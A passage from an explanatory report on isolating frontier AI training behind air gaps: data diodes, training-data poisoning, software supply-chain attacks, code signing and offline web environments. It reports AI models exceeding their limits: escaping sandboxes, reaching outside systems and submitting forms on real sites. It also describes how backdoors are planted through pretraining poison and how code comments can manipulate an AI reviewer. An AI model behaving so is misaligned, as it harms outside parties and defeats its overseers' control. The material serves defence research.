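| Venado | Classified research at three laboratories | About 1.7 MW |
| El Capitan | Nuclear weapons simulation | About 30 MW |
| TensorWave's contract with OpenAI | Commercial AI | 457 MW |
| Campus in Abilene, Texas | Commercial AI, mainly for OpenAI | About 1,200 MW planned |
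| Amazon's government expansion | Classified and unclassified government work | Nearly 1,300 MW planned |

The TensorWave figure, from *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), covers capacity that the cloud company will supply over six years. This is about 15 times the size of El Capitan, but it is contracted supply rather than a single training campus. The Abilene campus of OpenAI's Stargate project is a better comparison for frontier training and would use about 40 times as much power as El Capitan. The difference in AI computing is larger still because newer chips do more work per watt.

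Amazon's planned government data centers could close much of this gap, but the company has not said how much of the capacity will be classified or whether any one site will be large enough for frontier training. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, starting construction in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud is restricted but not air-gapped, since customers can reach it over the internet.

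It may still be possible to isolate a gigawatt campus despite the difference in size. Neither ICD 705 nor Impact Level 6 sets a maximum size, and agencies that receive finished models have had little reason to build anything as large as a frontier training cluster. But a campus 40 times the size of El Capitan would need many more cleared technicians to replace failed parts, and more cables, pipes and deliveries would pass through its secure perimeter. El Capitan's record cannot show whether those problems would grow in proportion to size or become unmanageable.

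The laboratories also do some of their work outside isolated networks. El Capitan ran unclassified science before it moved to classified work, and it has a smaller unclassified companion, Tuolumne, with the same kind of chips. Engineers can fix many early faults during the unclassified period, while outside specialists still have easy access, and scientists can test some software on Tuolumne first. AI companies could copy both practices, but they would gain less if they kept changing the training software throughout the run, because each change would still have to cross into the isolated network.

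## Bringing training data into an isolated network

When Los Alamos put OpenAI's model on its supercomputer, the delivery fit into a few briefcases. A company training a frontier model in isolation would have to bring in the much larger training data, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Transferring text is manageable, but transferring large video collections is slow. Malicious content is a harder problem because nobody has a reliable way to detect it.

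### From the web to the training cluster

Suppose a company wants to add a collection of web pages to the data on its isolated network. Staff download the pages on ordinary internet-connected machines, then move them to a staging area for inspection. Thiergart and colleagues require this area to be separate so that malware that activates during inspection can't spread to the company's internal systems.

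Inspection software first checks that each file has the format its name indicates, rejects malformed files and scans the rest for known malware. It then converts the remaining files to simpler formats. A PDF can contain scripts and embedded files, for example, so the software extracts the text and discards everything else. Language model developers lose little from this, since they mostly want plain text. They could even convert the text to tokens at this stage, which would reduce the delivery to a list of whole numbers. A very short program could then reject any number outside the model's vocabulary, which would make conventional malware hard to hide in the data.

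The filters can have flaws, so NIST's catalog of security controls, which the SL5 standard builds on, includes a control for using at least two independent filters per data type. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms* gives the example of two JPEG filters that use image libraries from different vendors. A related control, described in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines*, arranges the filters in a single line so that no file can skip one.

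Staff then compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, and sign the list of hashes. The files cross the gap through a data diode or on disks. A computer on the other side recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. A match means the file has not changed since staff inspected it, but it could still contain something harmful that the inspection missed.

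### How a data diode works

An ordinary fiber-optic connection uses two strands of glass, one for each direction, and the simplest data diode leaves out the return strand. The outside end has only a light source and the inside end has only a sensor, so even an attacker who controlled the computers at both ends could not send data out through the link. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), which proposes diodes for electricity networks, says that a diode rarely needs patching, whereas a firewall needs regular firmware upgrades.

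According to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), standard fiber parts for a data diode cost less than $100, while proprietary units can cost more than $100,000. Both kinds need special software, because most internet software relies on replies, which a diode blocks.

When a computer downloads a file from a website, it normally confirms the packets it receives, and the website resends any that go missing. Over a diode, the two computers cannot even complete the opening exchange of messages. Commercial products get around this with an extra computer on each side. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, by the diode vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes how one computer ends the normal connection, the data crosses one way, and the other computer starts a new connection inside. The sender still doesn't learn whether the data arrived, so it keeps transmitting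 even if the receiving disk fills up halfway through.

Forward error correction reduces this problem by adding redundant data that lets the receiver reconstruct missing pieces. For example, a sender transmitting the numbers 5 and 9 can also send their sum, 14. A receiver that gets only 5 and 14 can then calculate the missing 9. Practical codes extend this idea to large groups of blocks. With some of them, the sender can add 10 repair blocks to every 100 data blocks, and the receiver can recover all the data from any 100 of the 110.

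Suppose a company sends 60 terabytes in blocks of 1 megabyte, and the link randomly loses 1 percent of them. Without error correction, about 600,000 blocks would be missing. Adding 10 repair blocks to each group of 100 data blocks increases traffic by 10 percent and lets the receiver repair any group that loses no more than 10 blocks. The chance that a group loses more than that is about 1 in 60 million. Since there are 600,000 groups, the chance that the receiver can't repair at least one of them is roughly 1 percent.

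Real losses often come in bursts. If the receiver froze for one second at 10 gigabits per second, it would miss 1,250 blocks in a row. The sender therefore has to spread each group's blocks over a longer period, so that a burst removes only a few of them. If some blocks are still missing, someone inside can phone a colleague outside with a list of them, or the sender can repeat the transfer.

Some designs allow a small return signal just for confirmations, as the US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump does. An attacker who controls both sides can delay the confirmations in a pattern that encodes secret data. A true diode avoids this risk because it has no return path.

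Hand-carried disks meet the strict definition of an air gap and a diode does not, but disks are not necessarily safer. A disk can bring in malware, and it can also carry secrets out if it leaves the building again. A company could avoid the second risk by never letting a disk leave once it has entered.

### Cross-domain solutions and "Raise the Bar"

Military and intelligence agencies often use a diode as one component of a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway between networks with different security levels. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), describes three types. Access solutions let someone view a less secure network from a more secure one without moving files. Multi-level solutions store data with security labels and control who can see it. An AI company would need the third type, a transfer solution, which moves data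 between networks and filters it on the way. *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Bachicha, 2022), also counts hand-carried media as a method of cross-domain transfer.

A cross-domain solution is much more restrictive than a firewall. As Adam explains, a firewall typically connects networks at the same security level, filters individual packets and lets many kinds of traffic through. A cross-domain solution allows only a few services, such as email or file transfer, and inspects the content itself.

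Raise the Bar is the National Security Agency's program for making these gateways more secure. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it is meant to apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information, as well as those sold for export. Green Hills Software, which sells software for secure systems, says the NSA first published the requirements in 2018. Adam says the agency updates them every year to deal with new threats and known flaws. The requirements cover design, testing and deployment. They now require hardware to separate the networks, according to Coleman, Walker and Campbell in *How to Meet NCDSMO Requirements for Zero-Trust Hardware-enforced Security*.

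The testing is slow and expensive. A laboratory has to assess each new product and any later changes to it. Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. Owl Cyber Defense warned in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* that the requirements would affect cost and performance and drive some vendors out of the market.

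A private AI company does not have to follow Raise the Bar for its own commercial network. It might struggle to follow it alone, because the NSA keeps the detailed documents on restricted government sites, but it could buy a product that meets the requirements. The filters would probably be the hardest part to reuse. A filter that checks whether a file is well formed can stay the same for years, but one that looks for poisoned training data needs frequent updates as attackers change their methods. Sending every update to a government laboratory would leave the company using outdated filters.

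### How long the transfer takes

A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes. A link running at 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in about 13 hours, and error correction at the rate above would add a little over an hour. Ten petabytes of video would take about 93 days over the same link. A faster link would shorten these times, and in 2019 the company Controlled Interfaces demonstrated a one-way fiber connection with standard 100-gigabit parts.

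The table compares these cases with an illustrative set of 5 billion images at 100 kilobytes each. The last column gives the number of 30-terabyte disks needed to hold the data.

| Data | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second | Disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 TB | 13 hours | 1.3 hours | 2 |
| 5 billion images | 500 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 17 |
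| Video | 10 PB | 93 days | 9 days | 334 |

Disks are competitive for the largest transfers. Filling a 30-terabyte disk at 250 megabytes per second takes about 33 hours, but staff can fill hundreds at once. With enough equipment on both sides, 10 petabytes could cross on 334 disks in about a week, including transport. Tracking and inspecting that many disks would be tedious but feasible for an organization that can run a frontier data center.

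Text needs more transfer capacity if the company filters it for quality inside the isolated network. The company might prefer this because its filtering rules are a valuable part of its training methods, and a hacker who broke into the staging area could copy them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5.5 percent of web pages whose planted comments survived text extraction passed a standard set of filters. If a whole web crawl shrank by the same proportion, 60 terabytes of finished text would start as about 1.1 petabytes. Transferring that would take 10 days at 10 gigabits per second, which is inconvenient but short compared with a training run that lasts months.

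Volume is therefore an obstacle mainly for large collections of video and similar recordings, such as raw sensor data from robots, that have to arrive quickly or change often. Text and most image collections need only a good link or a box of disks. Data that models generate during training can stay inside the network. Stored web pages for agents to browse raise a different problem, because they go out of date.

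### How few poisoned documents it takes

An air gap does not filter what staff bring through it. An attacker who can't reach the training cluster can still publish a web page and wait for the company to collect it. Planting material in training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model seems normal.

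Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even for larger models. Earlier research generally assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

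Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

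In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of that length would take up about 1.7 megabytes of the 60 terabytes. Souly and colleagues did not test anything close to that scale, but their results give no reason to expect that more clean data would protect a larger model.

The planted behavior was very simple, though, and the study did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a model's learned habit of switching from English to German after a trigger.

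Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and included the later stages of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever it saw a file path containing "anthropic".

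The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 percent for the smallest. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the false rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software fix.

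This attack needed far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent corresponded to about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, Hu and colleagues found that the agent issued the command on just 1.4 percent of prompts. A small number of documents may be enough to plant a complex backdoor, but so far there is only evidence for a weak one.

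An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of doing this through comments on public websites. To avoid attacking real sites, they inserted text into stored copies of pages. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. At these rates, about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the final data, which is realistic with automated posting. But 250 might not be enough, because the comments averaged under 40 words, whereas the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

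The two 2026 studies differ on whether larger models are at greater risk after later training. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that later training removed more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived later training better in larger models. This difference may be because ordinary training examples often correct a general bias but rarely contain the trigger for a backdoor. Neither study used a model near frontier size, so the question remains open for frontier models.

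An air gap would partly protect against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, because an agent inside the isolated network could issue the command but could not reach the attacker's website. That protection would end once the company released a copy of the model to customers. Other backdoors would not need a connection. For example, an agent that automates AI research could insert subtle errors into experiments or approve malicious code that it was supposed to catch.

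### Screening rules and their limits

The SL5 standard treats poisoned data much like malware. All external data must stay in the staging area until automated detectors clear it. Thiergart and colleagues apply this rule to anything a model might read, including images, audio, video, code and configuration files, whatever the company plans to use it for. Training data and code for the company's infrastructure must meet stricter thresholds because mistakes there would do more damage.

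Data that a detector flags or can't process goes into quarantine, where people review it and admit or reject it. The company can review all the quarantined data or only a sample large enough to check how well the detectors work. Sampling is probably unavoidable. Fifteen trillion tokens is roughly 11 trillion words, and one person reading full time at 250 words a minute reads about 30 million words a year. If the detectors wrongly flagged 5 percent of the text, reviewing all of it would take nearly 19,000 people a full year.

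Automated screening is much more feasible. Running a model with 1 billion parameters over the whole dataset would take about 3 × 10²² operations, or 0.15 percent of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. It is unclear whether such a model would find the poisoned data.

Recent filters vary widely in how much poisoned data they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images paired with text, that caught an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples across 19 test datasets. The filter also removed 5.4 percent of the clean data. Three other filters caught between 7.4 and 46.9 percent on average. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports worse results for text. Its test set mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics, and most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best filter missed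 more than half of them, probably because they looked like normal questions and answers.

Even a good filter mainly makes poisoning more work for the attacker. If a filter caught 98.4 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant about 15,600. That is a useful obstacle, but a state could overcome it, and a capable attacker would first test the documents against known filters and keep the ones that passed. Hu and colleagues concluded that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned data, and also recommended favoring trusted sources and checking an agent's actions before they take effect.

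Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection an unsolved problem and require companies to invest in research on it and to keep samples of any attacks they find. Companies must also record which version of each detector screened which data, so that they can scan the data again when the detectors improve. A second scan might find poison in data that a model has already learned from. The company could then identify the affected model, but might have to retrain it from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered.

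## Bringing in software, patches and firmware

A company can screen training text by converting it to numbers and rejecting everything else. Software is harder to screen because it has to run. An isolated cluster needs a lot of software, most of which normally uses the internet for installation, updates or routine checks. All of these connections have established offline replacements. It is harder to decide how quickly to accept updates, since a new version may fix a dangerous flaw or bring in an attack.

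### What replaces the internet connection

Each machine in a training cluster runs an operating system, usually Linux, and a driver that lets it use the AI chips. The chips, network cards and power supplies contain firmware, low-level software stored in the device. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch run on top of the operating system and driver. Engineers often bundle a program and its libraries into a container so that the program runs the same way on thousands of machines.

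| What the cluster needs | Usual source | Offline replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system updates, drivers and firmware | Suppliers' download servers | Copies on an internal server |
| Libraries and containers | Public registries | An internal mirror |
| Software licenses | The supplier's license server | A license file or a license server on site |
| Certificates, which let computers prove their identity | Public certificate authorities | An internal certificate authority |
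| Time signals | Internet time servers | Local reference clocks |

Libraries need the most attention because they depend on other libraries, which have dependencies of their own. A single install command may download dozens of packages by authors the company has never heard of. Engineers can install from an internal mirror, a local copy of these packages, instead of a public registry such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). A mirror that holds only approved packages is safer than a full copy, but a researcher who needs anything else has to wait.

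Many companies run a proxy that looks like a mirror but fetches packages from the internet on request. This is convenient, but it is not an air gap, because an air-gapped mirror receives packages only when staff bring them in. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT's code environment blocked ordinary internet requests but let package installers use such proxies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in which models got onto the internet through an internal package service that had its own connection.

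An internal certificate authority issues certificates to the cluster's machines and publishes a list of revoked ones, which software would normally look up online. Staff have to renew certificates before they expire, or connections between machines will fail and training may stop.

Certificates also depend on accurate clocks, because a machine with the wrong date may reject a valid certificate as expired. An ordinary computer clock can drift by a second or more per day. Many internal time servers use GPS to stay accurate, but outsiders can fake GPS signals, and the SL5 standard bans wireless devices in secure areas. A commercial cesium clock avoids both problems and should drift by less than a millisecond in a year.

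### One library update, step by step

Suppose the company wants a new version of a library that loads training data. Staff use a connected machine outside the air gap to download the source code, the finished package and every dependency. They record each package's exact version and hash in a lock file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends this because an install command without a lock file can fetch different code each time.

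A version label is not enough to identify software, because the code behind it can be changed. In March 2026, attackers changed the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a tool that runs the security scanner Trivy, according to the internet company Akamai. Projects that requested the tool by one of those labels received the attackers' code. A project that identified the code by its hash would have kept the original.

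Staff next check the supplier's digital signature, if there is one. A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's signing key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since, but the code could still be harmful.

They then rebuild the library from its source code on a clean machine and compare the result with the supplier's package. Some differences are harmless, such as a timestamp that the build software inserts, but an unexplained one could be malware. If everything looks right, the company uses its own build.

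Engineers install the new version on a small copy of the cluster that has the same chips and software but no valuable weights or passwords. They repeat a training job with known results and check that the results and speed still match. Security staff watch for suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to contact an outside server.

Two people then approve the update and sign it with the company's own key. The update crosses the gap by diode or disk, as training data does. A computer inside verifies the signature and hashes and adds the library to the mirror. Engineers install it on a few machines first and on the rest after the next checkpoint, so that restarting loses little work. They keep the old version in case they need to revert to it.

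### When the supplier is already infected

These checks work much better against some attacks than others. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that built updates for SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. They inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the signatures were genuine. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected version. The malware waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, so a test lasting a few days could easily have missed it. Sonatype's *Offline, Not Off-Guard* cites the attack as an example of how a trusted supplier could spread malware to highly secure networks.

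The attack on xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, took even more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer of the project and then added a backdoor. The backdoor could have given the attacker remote access to Linux systems, according to the Technology Innovation Institute (2024). A Microsoft developer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

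LiteLLM is a popular Python library for sending requests to different companies' AI models. In March 2026, attackers used a publishing token exposed through the Trivy compromise to upload infected versions that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI quarantined these versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, after more than 119,000 downloads. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them allowed the infected versions. A developer could therefore have installed the malware without choosing to use LiteLLM.

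The table shows how two of the precautions would have worked in each case.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would a three-day wait have helped? | Would rebuilding from public source code have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | About 5 weeks | No | Yes, if staff used the project's code repository and not its release files |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | No | No, because the source code was not public |

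Rebuilding from source would have kept out the LiteLLM malware because the attackers had added it only to the finished packages. According to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*, researchers at two security companies found that the malware did not come from the project's source repository. The xz repository contained parts of the backdoor disguised as test files, but the script that activated them was only in the release files.

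A dependency cooldown, which means waiting a few days before installing a new version, is easy and stops many attacks. Willison (2026) called it probably the best current defense. Registry attacks keep happening. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported another registry attack on LiteLLM in October. In November, attackers published two infected versions of Microsoft's software for building AI agents. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used Microsoft's code (The Hacker News, *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials*, 2026).

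A cooldown depends on other people installing the update first and noticing a problem. It would help less against a state trying to get into one company's training cluster, since the state would have good reason to keep its malware inactive everywhere else.

Behind an air gap, the LiteLLM malware would be much less useful to its operators, because it could collect passwords but not send them out. An infected library could still sabotage a training run, for example by introducing small errors. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers could target software and training data together. Attackers could infect the tool that screens incoming data so that it lets their poisoned documents through.

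Firmware leaves a company more dependent on its suppliers, because chipmakers rarely publish enough source code for customers to rebuild it. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators in Weight Enclaves to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which they would verify using keys built into the hardware. This would stop an attacker who had taken over the server from replacing the firmware and turning off the chip's other protections. It would not stop an attacker who had infected the firmware before the manufacturer signed it, though the company could still delay the update and test it on a few chips.

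### How long a patch can wait

A slow process for bringing in patches leaves known flaws open for longer. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. An air gap stops outsiders from exploiting the flaw over the internet, but a malicious employee, malware from an earlier delivery, or a model in training that is good at hacking could still exploit it. A company with such a model should probably prioritize fixing flaws that would let code escape from its sandbox or gain administrator rights.

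Operators of classified networks rarely publish how long their patches take to arrive. For comparison, a 2021 CISA directive gave civilian federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws that attackers were exploiting. An isolated site could plausibly meet that deadline. For illustration, three days of waiting, one day to rebuild, three days of testing and one day for approval and transfer would take eight days before installation. An operating system update that caused training errors could take much longer.

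Some flaws are too dangerous to leave open for eight days. PyPI acknowledges that cooldowns should not delay urgent security patches, and some automatic update tools skip the wait for them by default. An attacker could exploit this by presenting an infected release as a security fix. A safer method is to copy only the lines that fix the flaw into the version already in use, since reviewers can read a small change in full. If that would take too long, staff can sometimes turn off the vulnerable feature until the patch is ready.

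The company also has to learn that a flaw exists. CISA (2024) says suppliers are responsible for notifying customers about vulnerabilities, but an isolated machine cannot receive the notice. Someone outside therefore needs an up-to-date list of all the software inside, including the dependencies of dependencies. The list needs protection because an attacker could use it to work out which flaws to look for.

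Patching also disrupts a training run that lasts for months. New drivers or firmware usually require a restart, and a changed library can slightly alter the calculations. Engineers may prefer to freeze every version until the run ends, but unpatched flaws would then accumulate while the machines held the most valuable model.

### Signed code beside the weights

Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave. This rule covers outside software, researchers' own code, and operator binaries, which are small compiled programs that carry out individual operations such as multiplying two matrices.

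Requiring chips to run only signed code conflicts with a common way to speed up training. PyTorch can generate new chip code while a program is running, tailored to the size of the data it is processing. The chip would reject this code because it would be unsigned. Engineers could compile all the versions they expected to need in advance and have them signed, but an unexpected data size could then stop the job or force it to use slower code.

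The rule would be unworkable if a person had to review every change. Suppose 100 researchers each change their code 10 times a day, and each review takes 30 minutes. The company would need 500 hours of review per day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. If the researchers tried most of their changes on smaller models outside the enclave and each sent in only one per day, six or seven reviewers would be enough.

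A company could reduce the work further by signing a general training program once and letting researchers change its settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each correction to the model) or the mix of data. The program would have to reject any setting outside an approved range. A researcher with a new training method would still need new code. If the settings became flexible enough to describe any method, they would amount to a programming language, and the signature would guarantee very little.

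Automated review could handle most of the remaining changes, probably with the help of AI models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that code can contain text designed to manipulate an AI reviewer. For example, an attacker might add a comment saying that the security team has already approved a suspicious function. The company could use ordinary software to remove comments before the review, but an attacker could also hide instructions in variable names.

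The rule also depends on protecting the system that signs the code. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran an infected version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The process had access to a signing certificate at the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that experts attributed the Axios attack to North Korean hackers.

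That May, another infected package reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that also contained signing certificates. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was introducing a minimum waiting period for new packages but had not yet applied it to the two devices. OpenAI replaced its certificates and found no malicious software signed with the old ones.

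Someone who stole an enclave's signing key could make malicious code look approved, though they would still have to get the code inside. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, called for stronger protection of the systems that build and distribute software. For an enclave, this could mean keeping the key in a tamper-resistant device on the isolated network and requiring two people to authorize its use. Automated approvals would need a different safeguard, such as a separate key that works only for low-risk changes.

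## Training AI agents without live internet access

Staff can bring software into an isolated cluster one approved release at a time. This process doesn't work for web pages when the model chooses which ones to open, as it does when it practices web research. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced live browsing during frontier training with a stored copy of the web. A stored copy removes one of the main reasons a training cluster needs internet access, although OpenAI's own cluster still has outside connections.

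### Why agents practiced on the live web

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. Companies train agents largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts each task many times and software reinforces the behavior that scored well. The earlier training phase, in which the model learns to predict text, involves no browsing, so it is easier to isolate from the internet.

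The live web was the most convenient place for agents to practice. It already had search engines, shops, forums and billions of pages, including the sites that customers would later ask the agents to use. But each page request is a connection to the outside, and the model picks the address. Training on 10,000 research questions, with 50 attempts at each and 40 page requests per attempt, would take 20 million requests. Many websites slow down or block automated visitors long before that.

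### How an offline web works

OpenAI saves many real web pages and builds a search index for them, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). For example, a task might ask when a bridge reopened after repairs. The model types a query, and the search tool looks it up in the local index instead of sending it to a commercial search engine. The model chooses a result and receives the saved page. It may open several more before it answers. The scoring software then compares the answer with the correct date.

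If the model requests a page that isn't in the collection, it gets an error. Staff could log these failed requests and add the missing pages later. A server that fetched them from the internet automatically would be more convenient, but it would restore the outside connection, as do the package proxies that some companies use instead of a true mirror. The collection's size is not a serious obstacle. A billion pages at 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could transfer in under a day.

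An agent can read saved pages, but it can't use them to place an order or edit a document. Those tasks require a simulated site, with working software and a database behind the pages. WebArena, an academic project from 2023, is an early example that researchers can run on their own machines. It includes a shop, a forum, a content management system and a code-sharing platform, along with a map and an encyclopedia.

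According to Huxiu, WebArena scores an agent by its results. If the task is to look up an order, the software checks the agent's answer. For a task like creating a code repository, it checks whether the site now contains one that meets the requirements. Researchers can then reset the site so that the next attempt starts from the same state. The best GPT-4-based agent at the time completed about 14 percent of the tasks, compared with 78 percent for people.

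Newer work uses language models to simulate parts of the web. In ZeroSearch, a method that Alibaba researchers published in 2025, a second model replaces the search engine. It generates documents in response to each query, some useful and some misleading, and the share of misleading ones rises during training. This removes the need for live internet access and for collecting pages, but the agent trains on text that may be false.

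### What a stored copy loses and gains

The most obvious loss is fresh content, because a saved page about hotel prices or a software product does not change after staff collect it. This probably matters little for learning basic research skills, such as choosing search terms and comparing sources, since the company can write questions that the saved pages answer. It matters more for learning to follow a developing story or to notice that a page is out of date.

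Working accounts are harder to reproduce offline than saved web pages. On the live web, an agent can register, receive a confirmation email, log in and change an order. Engineers can build a fictional shop with fictional customers and inboxes, but they have to build a separate simulation for each kind of service. A realistic copy of an airline's booking system would take much more work than saving its home page.

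Real websites also crash, change their layout, and show pop-ups and CAPTCHAs unpredictably, and other users reply in unexpected ways. Engineers can add random delays and errors to a simulated site, but an agent would then practice only on the problems the engineers had thought of.

Training on stored copies of web pages makes results repeatable, which is especially useful in RL because training compares attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts to find the cheapest hotel in a city, and halfway through, one hotel raises its price. On the live web, the scoring software might mark correct answers as wrong and reward a lucky guess. With a stored copy, the prices are the same in every attempt, so the scores depend much more on what the model did. Engineers can also replay a failed attempt, or test two models months apart on identical pages.

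Training offline also protects other people from the model's mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. Some of the report's cases involved US government websites, although Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. On a simulated site, the same mistake would affect nobody, and engineers could train the model to avoid it.

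These benefits depend on well-built practice environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those it was using. Some tasks were broken, and others let the model earn a high score by cheating.

Anthropic then tested how much such flaws could matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment covered exploitable environments in general and did not compare stored websites with live ones, but it suggests that a company could make a model more dangerous by training it on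 a careless imitation of the web.

An agent may be unable to complete a task as intended if the offline collection lacks pages it needs. Anthropic warns that agents in this position often look for other ways to finish the task, which makes them more likely to go beyond what it allows. A company should therefore check before training starts that the collection contains the pages needed for each answer.

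A model might also fail to realize when it has left the simulation. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the models' initial instructions described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away later evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that has practiced only on imitation sites might be more likely to make this mistake after release.

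The limited evidence on how offline training affects ability is mixed and comes from small models. ZeroSearch found that an agent trained with a 7-billion-parameter model simulating a search engine answered questions about as well as one trained with a real search engine. With a 14-billion-parameter simulator, the agent did slightly better. DeepResearcher, a 2025 project from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained its agent on the live web and reported scores up to 7.2 points higher than those of agents trained on a stored document collection. Those agents differed in other ways too, so live access may not explain the whole gap. Both projects tested fairly short research questions, and training offline could reduce ability more for frontier agents that work for hours and use many kinds of software.

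### The pauses and policy changes of 2026

By the end of July 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside systems from environments meant to restrict them. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

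OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. It then paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. When the company described these measures on August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

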